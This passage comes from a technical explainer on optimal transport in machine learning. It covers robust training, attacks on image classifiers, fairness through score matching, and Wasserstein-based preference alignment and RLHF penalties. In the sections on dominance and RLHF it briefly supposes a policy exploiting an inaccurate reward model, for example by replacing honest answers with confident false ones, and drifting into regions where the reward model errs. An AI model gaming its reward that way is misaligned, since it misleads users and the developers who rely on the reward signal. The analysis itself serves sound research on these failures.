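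Gradient steps are sure to find the maximum in part 2 only if there is a single peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is L-Lipschitz, so that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most L. The penalty, γ times the squared distance, curves upwards at a rate of 2γ. If 2γ is greater than L, the loss minus the penalty therefore curves downwards everywhere and has one peak. In the example, L is 2, so the condition is γ > 1. Larger balls correspond to smaller values of γ, so the condition fails when a developer asks for too much robustness. It also fails for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. Finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives such as the ELU. Even then, they prove only that training approaches a point where the gradient of the robust loss is zero, and the parameters there may not be the best ones.

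The certificate bounds the loss for shifts of the true data distribution, not just of the training set. With high probability, for all θ, ρ and γ at once,

worst-case average loss ≤ γρ + (average perturbed loss on the training data) + sampling error.

The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the perturbations found at that γ. For a model with k parameters trained on n examples, the sampling error is of order √(k/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 images, √(k/n) is about 4, while a good classifier's average loss is well below 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses.

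They suggest applying the dual to test examples as well, which can give a much better certificate. For a fixed model and γ, the perturbed losses of independent test examples are also independent, and they lie between 0 and M if the loss does. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 test examples the true average exceeds the observed average by at most 0.019·M, with a probability of 99.9%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the dimension of the inputs. But it requires the exact maximum for each example, because a search that stops too early underestimates the perturbed loss.

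The 2017 experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every method Sinha and colleagues compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under attacks with small perturbations, their method made fewer errors than ordinary training and three earlier forms of adversarial training, which also train on perturbed inputs, but it did worse than those earlier forms under large perturbations. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. On a synthetic problem with two-dimensional inputs, the certificate was almost equal to the measured worst case near the trained radius, but the comparison left out the sampling error.

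### How large to make the ball

A developer may train for the worst case within a Wasserstein ball because the training data are only a sample of the true distribution, or because the data after deployment may come from a different distribution. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) distinguish a radius that guards against sampling error, which should shrink to zero as the sample grows, from one that guards against attacks, which should stay fixed.

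The simplest protection against sampling error is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, because the worst-case loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the true loss. But with n samples in d dimensions, the radius this requires can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). In the 20-dimensional cube discussed earlier, a ball around 10,000 samples needs a W1 radius of at least 0.55. Minimising the worst-case loss over such a large ball could make the model much less accurate.

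The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the ball need not contain the true distribution. It is enough for the worst-case loss to exceed the true loss, and a single loss function responds to only some of the differences between a sample and its distribution. For example, if a loss rises with slope 1 along one side of the cube, its average over 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.0029. If examples may move outside the cube, the worst-case average over a W1 ball of radius ρ is exactly ρ above the sample average. A radius of 0.01 therefore allows for a sampling error of more than three standard errors, even though the true distribution is at least 0.55 away from the sample.

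Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extends this idea to general losses. In a small ball, the worst-case loss exceeds the average by roughly the radius times the loss's variation, measured by its Lipschitz constant or the size of its gradient. For suitable distributions, the sampling error is of order variation/√n, so a radius of order 1/√n can cover it. The constant in this radius must be large enough for every model that training might choose, so it depends on how flexible the models are. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) cites proofs that this rate is the best possible for large samples. But according to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), no earlier result had combined this rate with an exact upper bound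 in a general setting.

For a fixed radius, Birrell and Shen bound how much the lowest worst-case loss can differ between the sample and the true distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz in the input, then with 50,000 examples the chance that the sample value is too low by more than 2D + 0.01 is at most 1 in 22,000. D measures the flexibility of the models, and under suitable conditions it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The developer cannot use sampling theory to predict how far the data will shift after deployment, and so has to choose that part of the radius from other evidence.

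The input dimension can still matter, because an upper bound is useful only if training can make it small. Liu, Jiao and colleagues point out, for regression, that training cannot do this if no available network fits the target function. They bound the gap between a robustly trained network's worst-case loss and the best achievable one. For a target function with smoothness α, d-dimensional inputs and n training examples, the bound shrinks like n^(−α/(2d+3α)), apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and α = 1, halving the bound takes about 9 trillion times as much data.

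### Wasserstein attacks on image classifiers

Adversarial training for images usually limits how far each image can move, for example to 8/255 of the brightness range at every pixel. This corresponds to a W∞ ball. A W2 ball of the same radius also lets some images move further if others move less, so its worst case is at least as bad. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tested a well-known robust network, which classified 57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under W∞ attacks but 43% under W2 attacks of the same radius.

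Bai and colleagues also note that a fixed γ may not suit the radius a developer has in mind. In the worked example, γ = 3 is the right price for ρ = 1.25, not for 0.2. They therefore use an approximation for small W2 radii δ:

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + δ · (root-mean-square size of the gradient).

Under the approximation, each image moves a distance proportional to the size of its gradient. They used this to fine-tune five robust networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 20 passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly before and after fine-tuning.

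| Extra data in the original training | Unaltered images | W∞ attack | W2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the network above) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| None | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| External photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

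All five networks became more accurate under W2 attacks and less accurate on unaltered images. The three originally trained on extra data also lost accuracy under W∞ attacks. The tests used particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower the accuracy measured under attack.

### Overfitting to the attacks

Robust training can also overfit, with accuracy on attacked test images rising at first and then falling as training continues. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to sampling error, which a Wasserstein ball chosen for attacks does not account for. Their method adds a second budget, measured by KL divergence, for reweighting the images after perturbing them. It gives more weight to images with a high loss, as if the training sample had contained too few of them.

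In CIFAR-10 experiments with a standard network, an existing Wasserstein method peaked at 53.2% accuracy under attack and finished at 46.6%. The new method peaked at 52.0% and finished at 48.6%. The new method reduces the decline, but a developer who could stop the older method at its peak would get a slightly more robust network. A larger KL budget reduces overfitting further but lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 84.8% with no KL budget to 80.4% with a budget of 0.2.

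The method also comes with a theorem that the robust training loss is an upper bound on the true loss, except with a probability of at most

e^(−κn) · (4/r)^m,

where κ is the KL budget and m is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover all possible examples. The experiments used κ = 0.1, n = 50,000 and an attack radius of 8/255. Ignoring labels, r is then 4/255, and the theorem says something only if m is below about 900. The 50,000 training photographs would have to fall into 900 groups, with no pixel differing by more than 8/255 within a group. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that m is manageable because CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of only about 26, but covering a 26-dimensional set this finely takes roughly 10⁴⁷ balls. The improvement in the experiments is real, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

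### Certificates without a Lipschitz constant

The approximation that Bai and colleagues use can be lower than the true worst case, so it is not a certificate. In the worked example, it gives 7.0, while the true worst case is 7.2. The Lipschitz bound is a true upper bound, but it is infinite for a loss such as z².

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives an upper bound that needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a gradient. The bound uses the largest increase in loss that a move of length t can cause from any data point. In the example, this is 6t + t², from the point 3. For a W2 ball, Chu writes the increase as a function of the squared length s = t², which gives 6√s + s, and takes the smallest concave function that is never below it. A concave function's value at an average is at least the average of its values, so the value at the average squared move bounds the average increase in loss.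 In the example, 6√s + s is already concave, and the bound is 5 + 6√0.2 + 0.2 = 7.88. This exceeds 7.2 because the calculation assumes that a move can increase the loss as much from the other point as from 3.

The largest increase is hard to compute for a deep network. Chu uses a looser version that combines bounds across layers, and reports that it was tighter than Lipschitz certificates on real regression data.

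### Robust preference training for language models

Developers often train language models on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response y⁺ relative to the rejected response y⁻. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is

m = β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

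Here π is the policy (the model being trained), π_ref is the reference model (usually an earlier version of the policy), and β is a chosen constant. A model trained on one group's preferences may suit other users badly. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes versions of DPO and REBEL, another preference-learning method, that are designed to be robust to such differences in preferences.

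Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, place a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of whole comparisons, so prompts, responses and labels can all shift. They cannot compute the worst case for a large model, so their method, WDPO, adds the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss, as in the approximation for images. They rely on a result for radii of order 1/√n, which suits sampling error better than a large change in users. They also prove, only for a simplified class of models, that the parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

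When models trained on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text were tested on preferences that increasingly rewarded angry text, DPO's performance dropped, while WDPO's stayed stable. A second experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on preferences from a reward model and tested on standard benchmarks. WDPO scored 0.62 on following instructions and 0.06 on mathematics, while DPO scored 0.55 and 0.08. A version with a KL ball scored higher than both, with 0.74 on following instructions and 0.19 on mathematics.

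*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates three kinds of shift and gives each its own radius. The mix of user groups can change, the prompts can change, and people can prefer a different response to the same prompt. For preferences, the radius ρ is the largest share of labels that may flip. If the margin m is positive, flipping a label raises the loss by m, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρm. With ρ = 0.05, this loss is lowest at a margin of log 19, or about 2.9, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For prompts, TPO perturbs the embedding and keeps both responses fixed.

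The tests used two small models and comparisons built from a collection of emotional texts. Jian and Yang simulated a shift in prompts by replacing words with synonyms. The table shows the average percentage of test comparisons that each model ranked correctly.

| Shift | Qwen 0.5B, DPO | Qwen 0.5B, WDPO | Qwen 0.5B, TPO | LLaMA 1B, DPO | LLaMA 1B, WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
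| Mix of groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

WDPO improved on DPO under every shift for the Qwen model, but under none for the LLaMA model. Jian and Yang report that TPO had the best average accuracy on both models. On Qwen, it beat DPO by 2 to 3 percentage points under each shift.

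### Requests outside the ball

A certificate for a language model would bound the average loss over a distribution of requests. Suppose the W1 radius is 0.01 and a new kind of request lies at distance 1 from everything in the data. A distribution in which these requests make up 1% can be inside the ball. If a user sends only these requests, their distribution is at distance 1, a hundred times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Even inside the ball, the average loss can be small while the loss on a few requests is large, as with the rare prompts discussed earlier.

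The ground cost determines whether a rephrased request counts as new. If it is the share of words that change, replacing one word in ten with a synonym gives a distance of 0.1, but a full paraphrase or a translation can give a distance of 1. A ground cost based on embeddings may put the paraphrase closer if the embeddings capture the shared meaning. People who want harmful answers can try many wordings until one works, so the requests that matter most may be unlike any in a synonym test.

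Enlarging the ball causes a different problem, because a larger ball can include inputs that need a different answer. The earlier questions about drinking water and bleach are close together but need opposite answers. A method that moves the prompt and keeps the preferred response fixed treats the answer to one question as the right answer to the other. Sinha and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits had the same problem. When they altered an 8 until their network classified it as a 3, the mistake looked reasonable to a human, but the label in the loss was still 8.

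A model with a low loss can still produce harmful output. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 10% each, and training reduces these to 5% and 0.05%. With β = 1, the margin is log 100, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. The total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to about 95%. The loss for this comparison is the same whether those responses are harmless or dangerous, so a developer cannot determine which they are from a bound on the worst-case average loss. The developer has to sample responses from the trained model and check them for harm. The main experiments on WDPO and TPO did not include this check.

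## Matching distributions of scores: fairness and preference alignment

If a developer reduces each output to one number, the Wasserstein distance can be calculated exactly with little compute, and its sampling error no longer depends on the size of an image or a text. The number might be a lender's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay, or a chatbot answer's rating from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The guarantee then applies only to these numbers.

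### The area between two curves

On a line, the best transport plan matches values in order. Let q_A(u) be the value below which a share u of distribution A lies, and let F_A(τ) be the share of A at or below τ. Then

W1(A, B) = ∫ |q_A(u) − q_B(u)| du = ∫ |F_A(τ) − F_B(τ)| dτ.

Both integrals give the area between the two cumulative curves, the first using horizontal slices and the second using vertical ones.

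Suppose a lender's model scores three applicants from group A at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and three from group B at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Matching them in order takes moves of 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so W1 is the average, 0.1. If the lender accepts everyone above a threshold, a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 accepts all of group A and two thirds of group B, and one between 0.7 and 0.9 accepts a third of group A and none of group B. At all other thresholds, the acceptance rates are equal. Multiplying the gap of one third by the total width of the two ranges, 0.3, gives 0.1, which equals W1.

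Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues prove in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) that, for scores between 0 and 1, the W1 distance between two groups' scores equals the gap in their acceptance rates, averaged over all thresholds. It also equals the average share of decisions that would change if one group's scores were moved to match the other's, because moving a score from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the decision only when the threshold lies between those values.

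A lender uses one threshold, however, and the gap there can be much larger than the average. For example, if a fifth of group A scores 0.55, the corresponding fifth of group B scores 0.45, and everyone else's scores match, then W1 is 0.02 but the gap is 20 percentage points at every threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. If neither group's score density exceeds C, the gap changes at a rate of at most C as the threshold moves, so it is at most √(C·W1) at any threshold. For C = 2 and W1 = 0.02, this bound is also 20 percentage points.

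It is just as easy to measure the largest gap directly. With 10,000 people in each group, the measured gap is within about 4 percentage points of the true one at every threshold at once, with a probability of 99.9%. (This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for cumulative curves.)

### Penalising and repairing unequal scores

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates for groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. Jiang and colleagues require it at every threshold, so all groups must have the same distribution of scores. Equal average scores, a common substitute, do not guarantee this.

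One way to match score distributions across groups is to move each group's distribution towards the barycentre, the distribution with the lowest average W1 distance from the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. Using the barycentre as the target changes the fewest decisions, averaged over thresholds. With two groups of unequal size, the triangle inequality implies that the barycentre is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's scores move.

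During training, the model minimises

α · (prediction loss) + (1 − α) · β · (sum over groups of W1 between the group's scores and the barycentre).

Each step sorts a group's scores, matches them by rank with scores from the barycentre, and pushes every score towards its match. A "blind" variant leaves the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs, so the developer needs the attribute only during training.

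The other method adjusts a trained model's scores by matching quantiles. A person at the 70th percentile of their own group receives the score at the 70th percentile of the barycentre. This is fast, but it requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use.

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression, effectively a network with a single unit. The four tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (four groups by race and gender), whether a loan applicant is a good risk (two age groups), whether a bank customer subscribes to a deposit (five age groups), and whether a community has a high crime rate (eight groups by racial make-up). The table gives the percentage of errors at a threshold of 0.5, and then the gap in acceptance rates between two groups, averaged over thresholds and summed over all pairs of groups.

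| Method | Income | Credit | Bank | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2%, 0.806 | 24.8%, 0.103 | 9.4%, 0.610 | 11.6%, 7.649 |
| Penalty | 19.9%, 0.044 | 30.6%, 0.003 | 11.4%, 0.050 | 31.3%, 0.039 |
| Blind penalty | 23.0%, 0.023 | 30.6%, 0.010 | 11.4%, 0.018 | 31.3%, 0.051 |
| Matching quantiles | 17.4%, 0.042 | 25.8%, 0.023 | 10.0%, 0.062 | 32.1%, 0.680 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their methods were the fairest on every dataset and lost no more accuracy than earlier methods. The loss was still large on the crime data. Communities above the 70th percentile are labelled "high", so a model that always answers "low" is wrong about 30% of the time, and the penalised models were wrong 31.3% of the time. Their acceptance rates at a threshold of 0.5 were almost identical across groups, probably because they gave nearly every community the same answer. The credit results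 also suggest this, since both penalised models and an unrelated constrained method had no gap in acceptance rates at that threshold and exactly the same error.

These settings are extreme because Jiang and colleagues chose them to minimize the gap. Stopping training earlier leaves a larger gap but usually gives fewer errors. Matching quantiles did better on the income data, where it removed 95% of the gap and added 3.2 percentage points of error.

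### Equal scores with unequal errors

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 30 of 100 in group B. A lender who could predict perfectly who would repay would accept 60 from group A and 30 from group B, which violates demographic parity. To accept 45 from each group, the lender must turn away 15 people in group A who would repay and lend to 15 in group B who would not.

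Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, and a lender accepts a share t of repayers and a share f of defaulters in each group. The acceptance rates are then 0.6t + 0.4f and 0.3t + 0.7f, which are equal only if t = f. A lender with equal error rates and equal acceptance rates across groups therefore does no better than a lottery. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such incompatibilities as one of the field's crucial results. They also affect calibration, which requires people with the same score to repay equally often in every group.

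Equal distributions do not ensure that similar people receive similar scores. If two members of a group exchange scores, the group's distribution stays the same. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a model can satisfy parity without selecting the most qualified members of each group.

Matching quantiles avoids this problem because it keeps the order of scores within each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, propose keeping this order as a goal in its own right. But matching can give different scores to two people from different groups who started with the same score.

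Rosenblatt and Witter also argue that parity is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) disagrees and argues that, for any predictor that satisfies parity, there is a causal explanation that fits the data and under which the predictor treats individuals unfairly. A Wasserstein distance between groups contains no information about causes, so it cannot resolve this disagreement.

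### The case for demographic parity

Two people from different groups with the same score are alike only if the score means the same thing in both groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an employer who judges skill from CVs and interviews. If these understate one group's skills, and the groups are equally skilled, the gap in scores is a measurement error and parity corrects it. Parity can also be defended when skills do differ, on the grounds that the difference comes from unequal schools and opportunities, and an employer should not reinforce that inequality.

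These arguments suggest requiring parity exactly when the differences come from measurement error or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to that rule and conclude that the origin of the differences alone does not determine whether parity should be required.

A practical argument for parity is that it needs no labels. Checking error rates requires correct labels, and *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) points out that labels are often noisy or carry the prejudices of the people who assigned them. The same survey says that parity can serve as a form of affirmative action, since it favours a protected group whose observed qualifications are worse on average. Critics object for this reason that parity is not meritocratic and reduces efficiency.

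American employment guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb close to parity. If one group's hiring rate is below four fifths of another's, the employer may be liable for discrimination. A small W1 does not ensure that an employer passes this test, because W1 measures differences and the rule uses ratios. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a gap of one percentage point but a ratio of one half.

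For selective decisions, equality between groups matters most among high scores. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires the groups' score distributions to match only above a chosen level, and finds the predictions that meet this requirement with the smallest average squared change.

### Stochastic dominance

Some work on language models also tries to make two distributions equal. *APPA* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the distribution of a group's answers to survey questions with K ordered options, and uses 1 − W1/(K − 1) as the reward. If everyone in the group chooses 4 on a five-point scale, a model that chooses 5 earns 0.75 and one that chooses 1 earns 0.25.

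More often, developers want better scores, not equal ones. A distribution X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y if

q_X(u) ≥ q_Y(u) for every u between 0 and 1.

X dominates Y when every percentile of X is at least as high as the same percentile of Y. Equivalently, X falls below any given threshold no more often than Y does. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the classical theorem that this holds exactly when every non-decreasing utility function has at least as high an average under X as under Y. Dominance therefore implies that X's mean is at least as high as Y's. The converse is false, since scores of 0 and 10 have a higher mean than scores of 4 and 4 but a lower minimum.

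W1 is the sum of two areas between the quantile curves of X and Y, one where X's curve is higher and one where Y's is. The difference between these areas is the difference between the means. X dominates Y exactly when the area where Y's curve is higher is zero, so a training method can try to shrink that area.

### Alignment via Optimal Transport

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, introduced a method of this kind, Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). It scores a response y by log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the quantity that DPO compares between two responses to the same prompt. AOT instead asks for the scores of all preferred responses to dominate those of all rejected ones, so it can use data with only one rated response per prompt. Each training step has three parts:

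1. Draw n preferred and n rejected responses, and compute their scores.
2. Sort the preferred scores into u₁ ≤ … ≤ u_n and the rejected ones into v₁ ≤ … ≤ v_n.
3. Change the policy to lower the average of log(1 + e^(−β(u_i − v_i))).

The AOT loss is the DPO loss applied to responses of equal rank. Because the loss is convex in the difference between scores, matching by sorted order gives the lowest loss of any matching, so the AOT loss on a batch is never higher than the DPO loss. A low AOT loss is therefore weaker evidence than a low DPO loss that the policy ranks responses correctly.

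For example, suppose the preferred responses to three prompts score 1, 3 and 5, and the rejected responses to the same prompts score 2, 4 and 0. The policy ranks the first two pairs wrongly. But when each set is sorted, the preferred scores (1, 3, 5) dominate the rejected scores (0, 2, 4) by 1 at every rank. With β = 1, the AOT loss is 0.31 and the DPO loss is 0.88. In a batch of n pairs, the preferred scores can dominate even if the policy ranks only one pair correctly.

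AOT also has a version for paired data, which takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt. The training aims for the distribution of these differences under the policy to dominate their distribution under the reference model.

Melnyk and colleagues prove that the expected violation of dominance on new data shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples. The violation is the average of max(0, v − u)² over matching quantiles. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and vary smoothly with the parameters, that some policy in the class achieves dominance, and that training finds the exact minimum on the n samples. The rate avoids the curse of dimensionality because the scores are single numbers, but its constant grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as in Sinha and colleagues' certificate. Melnyk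 and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, but even 10 million weights and 60,000 comparisons would give a factor of √(10,000,000/60,000) ≈ 13, so the theorem guarantees little for the models they trained.

In May 2024, AOT was among the best methods for models with 7 billion parameters. Melnyk and colleagues trained one such model, Merlinite-7B, on more than 60,000 comparisons and tested it on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. Unpaired AOT raised the score from 17.1 to 31.3, paired AOT to 29.9, and DPO to 27.4. The methods had similar scores on six other benchmarks, including school mathematics, where DPO scored 52.0 and unpaired AOT 51.8. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) used AOT as a baseline on another model and reported a higher AlpacaEval score for its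 own method, which uses transport to set how much each token counts.

These scores measure general usefulness. Melnyk and colleagues say that AOT is not enough to make a deployed model safe. The dominance it optimizes for concerns the probabilities of responses already in the training data, not the quality of new ones. Preferred responses can dominate rejected ones while both become less likely, as in the earlier DPO example.

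### Constraining the harm of new responses

A successor, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), applies dominance to the responses the model generates. It starts from Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises the reward while limiting the average cost. A low average can hide rare, severe harms. The paper's method, RAD, samples new responses, computes the quantiles of their costs, and compares these with the quantiles for the reference model. It uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to make the comparison differentiable.

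RAD requires the area where the policy's costs are lower than the reference model's to be at least 10. This does not ensure dominance, because it places no limit on the area where the policy's costs are higher. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while 99% of the policy's responses have a cost of −20 and the other 1% have a cost of 500. The first area is 19.8, so the policy meets the requirement even though its worst responses are far more harmful than the reference model's.

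The same problem remains when the upper quantiles get more weight. If only the worst tenth of responses counts, the example still meets the requirement, with an improvement of 18, even though the average cost of that tenth rises from 0 to 32. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint alone does not guarantee dominance, and write that the area of higher costs typically approaches zero as training converges. A developer could instead constrain the difference between the two areas, which is the same as directly limiting the average cost of the worst tenth.

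They tested RAD on a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe. It then shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated each version less harmful, equally harmful or more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Method | Safe according to the cost model | Less, equally, more harmful than Safe RLHF |
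|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% |

Giving more weight to the worst responses seems to help, but weighting all quantiles equally was no better than limiting the average. The HarmBench percentages varied by up to 15 points between three training runs, so only the last row suggests a clear advantage. HarmBench is still the more informative test, because RAD trains against the cost model, and scoring responses with that same model cannot reveal its mistakes.

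Another successor, *PLOT* (2026), applies optimal transport to the model's distribution over tokens, with a cost that reflects the tokens' meaning. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes another that uses transport to move the model towards a desired reference distribution and away from an undesired one.

### What dominance guarantees

If a developer could show that the rewards of a policy's new responses dominate those of the reference model, low rewards would be no more common than before. Unlike the margin bound, this guarantee needs no safety margin.

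Stochastic dominance compares the overall distributions of rewards, so answers to individual prompts can still get worse. Suppose users ask a medical question and a casual one equally often. The reference model's answers earn rewards of 5 and 1, respectively, and the new policy's earn 2 and 6. The new policy's rewards dominate because its lower reward exceeds the reference model's lower reward (2 > 1) and its higher reward exceeds the reference model's higher reward (6 > 5), but its medical answer scores 3 points lower. A developer would have to compare the two models on each prompt, or at least within each important category of prompts, to rule this out.

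The guarantee also depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model scores a confident false answer 8 and an honest "I don't know" 4, a policy that replaces honest answers with false ones achieves dominance. If the reward were always within e of true quality for both models' responses, dominance in reward would limit the loss of true quality to 2e at every quantile. For example, if the reward model were accurate to within half a point, no quantile of true quality could fall by more than one point.

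But e must hold for the responses the new policy produces. Training favours responses with high rewards, including those that the reward model overrates, so the model's errors on these responses can be much larger than on its test data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tries to reduce such errors in the reward model itself by matching the joint distribution of responses and rewards to the labelled data. It notes that an ordinary coupling must match every example, including the wrongly labelled ones, so an exact match would reproduce the labelling errors.

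## Penalising a language model for leaving its reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model rates highly, and penalises it for moving away from an earlier model. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, which does not depend on how similar two words are. A Wasserstein penalty is smaller when the model replaces a word with a similar one. The Wasserstein penalty improved answers in small experiments, but it offers little protection against harmful changes to a single word, such as deleting "not".

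### Why RLHF needs a penalty

RLHF has three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on example answers. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. A copy of the reference model, the policy, writes answers to prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes it to increase (average reward) − β · (distance from the reference model).

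The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike those that people compared, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this effect on answers that policies wrote during training, using a more powerful model in place of human judges. The reward model ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly when its training data supported every token (a word or piece of a word) in the context where it appeared, but only 58.1% when the answers contained unsupported tokens. Guessing would give 50%. Answers with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on.

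The KL divergence is convenient because the divergence between two models' distributions of whole answers is exactly a sum with one term per token position. Each term is the average divergence between the models' next-token distributions, taken over text that the policy writes. Training can therefore subtract β·log(π(token)/π_ref(token)) from the reward at each token, where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model.

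### Cat, kitten and table

Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, illustrate the weakness of KL divergence with the task of naming a small cat in a picture. The reference model's most likely word is "cat", one policy's is "kitten" and another's is "table". If each model puts all its probability on that word, both policies have an infinite KL divergence from the reference and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of log 2 from it.

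Real language models give every token some probability, so the KL divergence is finite, but it is still the same for both policies. Suppose the ground cost is 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten" and 1 between "table" and either of them. The reference model gives "cat" 90% and the other two words 5% each.

| | Policy favouring "kitten" | Policy favouring "table" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of cat, kitten, table | 50%, 45%, 5% | 50%, 5%, 45% |
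| KL(policy, reference) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| W1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Both policies have moved 40% of the probability away from "cat", but W1 charges five times as much for moving it to "table".

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

Na and colleagues call their method Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR). It computes a penalty for every token in four steps:

1. Before training, compute the ground cost between tokens as the straight-line distance between their embeddings in the reference model. These costs stay fixed.
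2. At each position in an answer, run Sinkhorn's algorithm on the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model. It starts from the table exp(−λC), where C holds the costs. Na and colleagues set λ, which corresponds to 1/ε in the earlier description, to 100.
3. Take the logarithm of the row factor for the token that the policy wrote, and divide it by λ. The result, φ, is the token's penalty.
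4. Subtract β·φ from the reward, and update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The number φ is a dual variable, like the coal prices in the first section. It measures how fast the distance grows when the policy gives that token more probability. With exact W1 in the example, φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat" under the first policy, and 1 higher for "table" than for "cat" under the second. The KL penalty on the favoured word is log 9, or about 2.2, in both cases. (One proposition in the paper puts a minus sign before the logarithm, but its proof gives a plus. The penalties in the experiments rise with the KL penalty, with a correlation of 0.917, as they should with a plus.)

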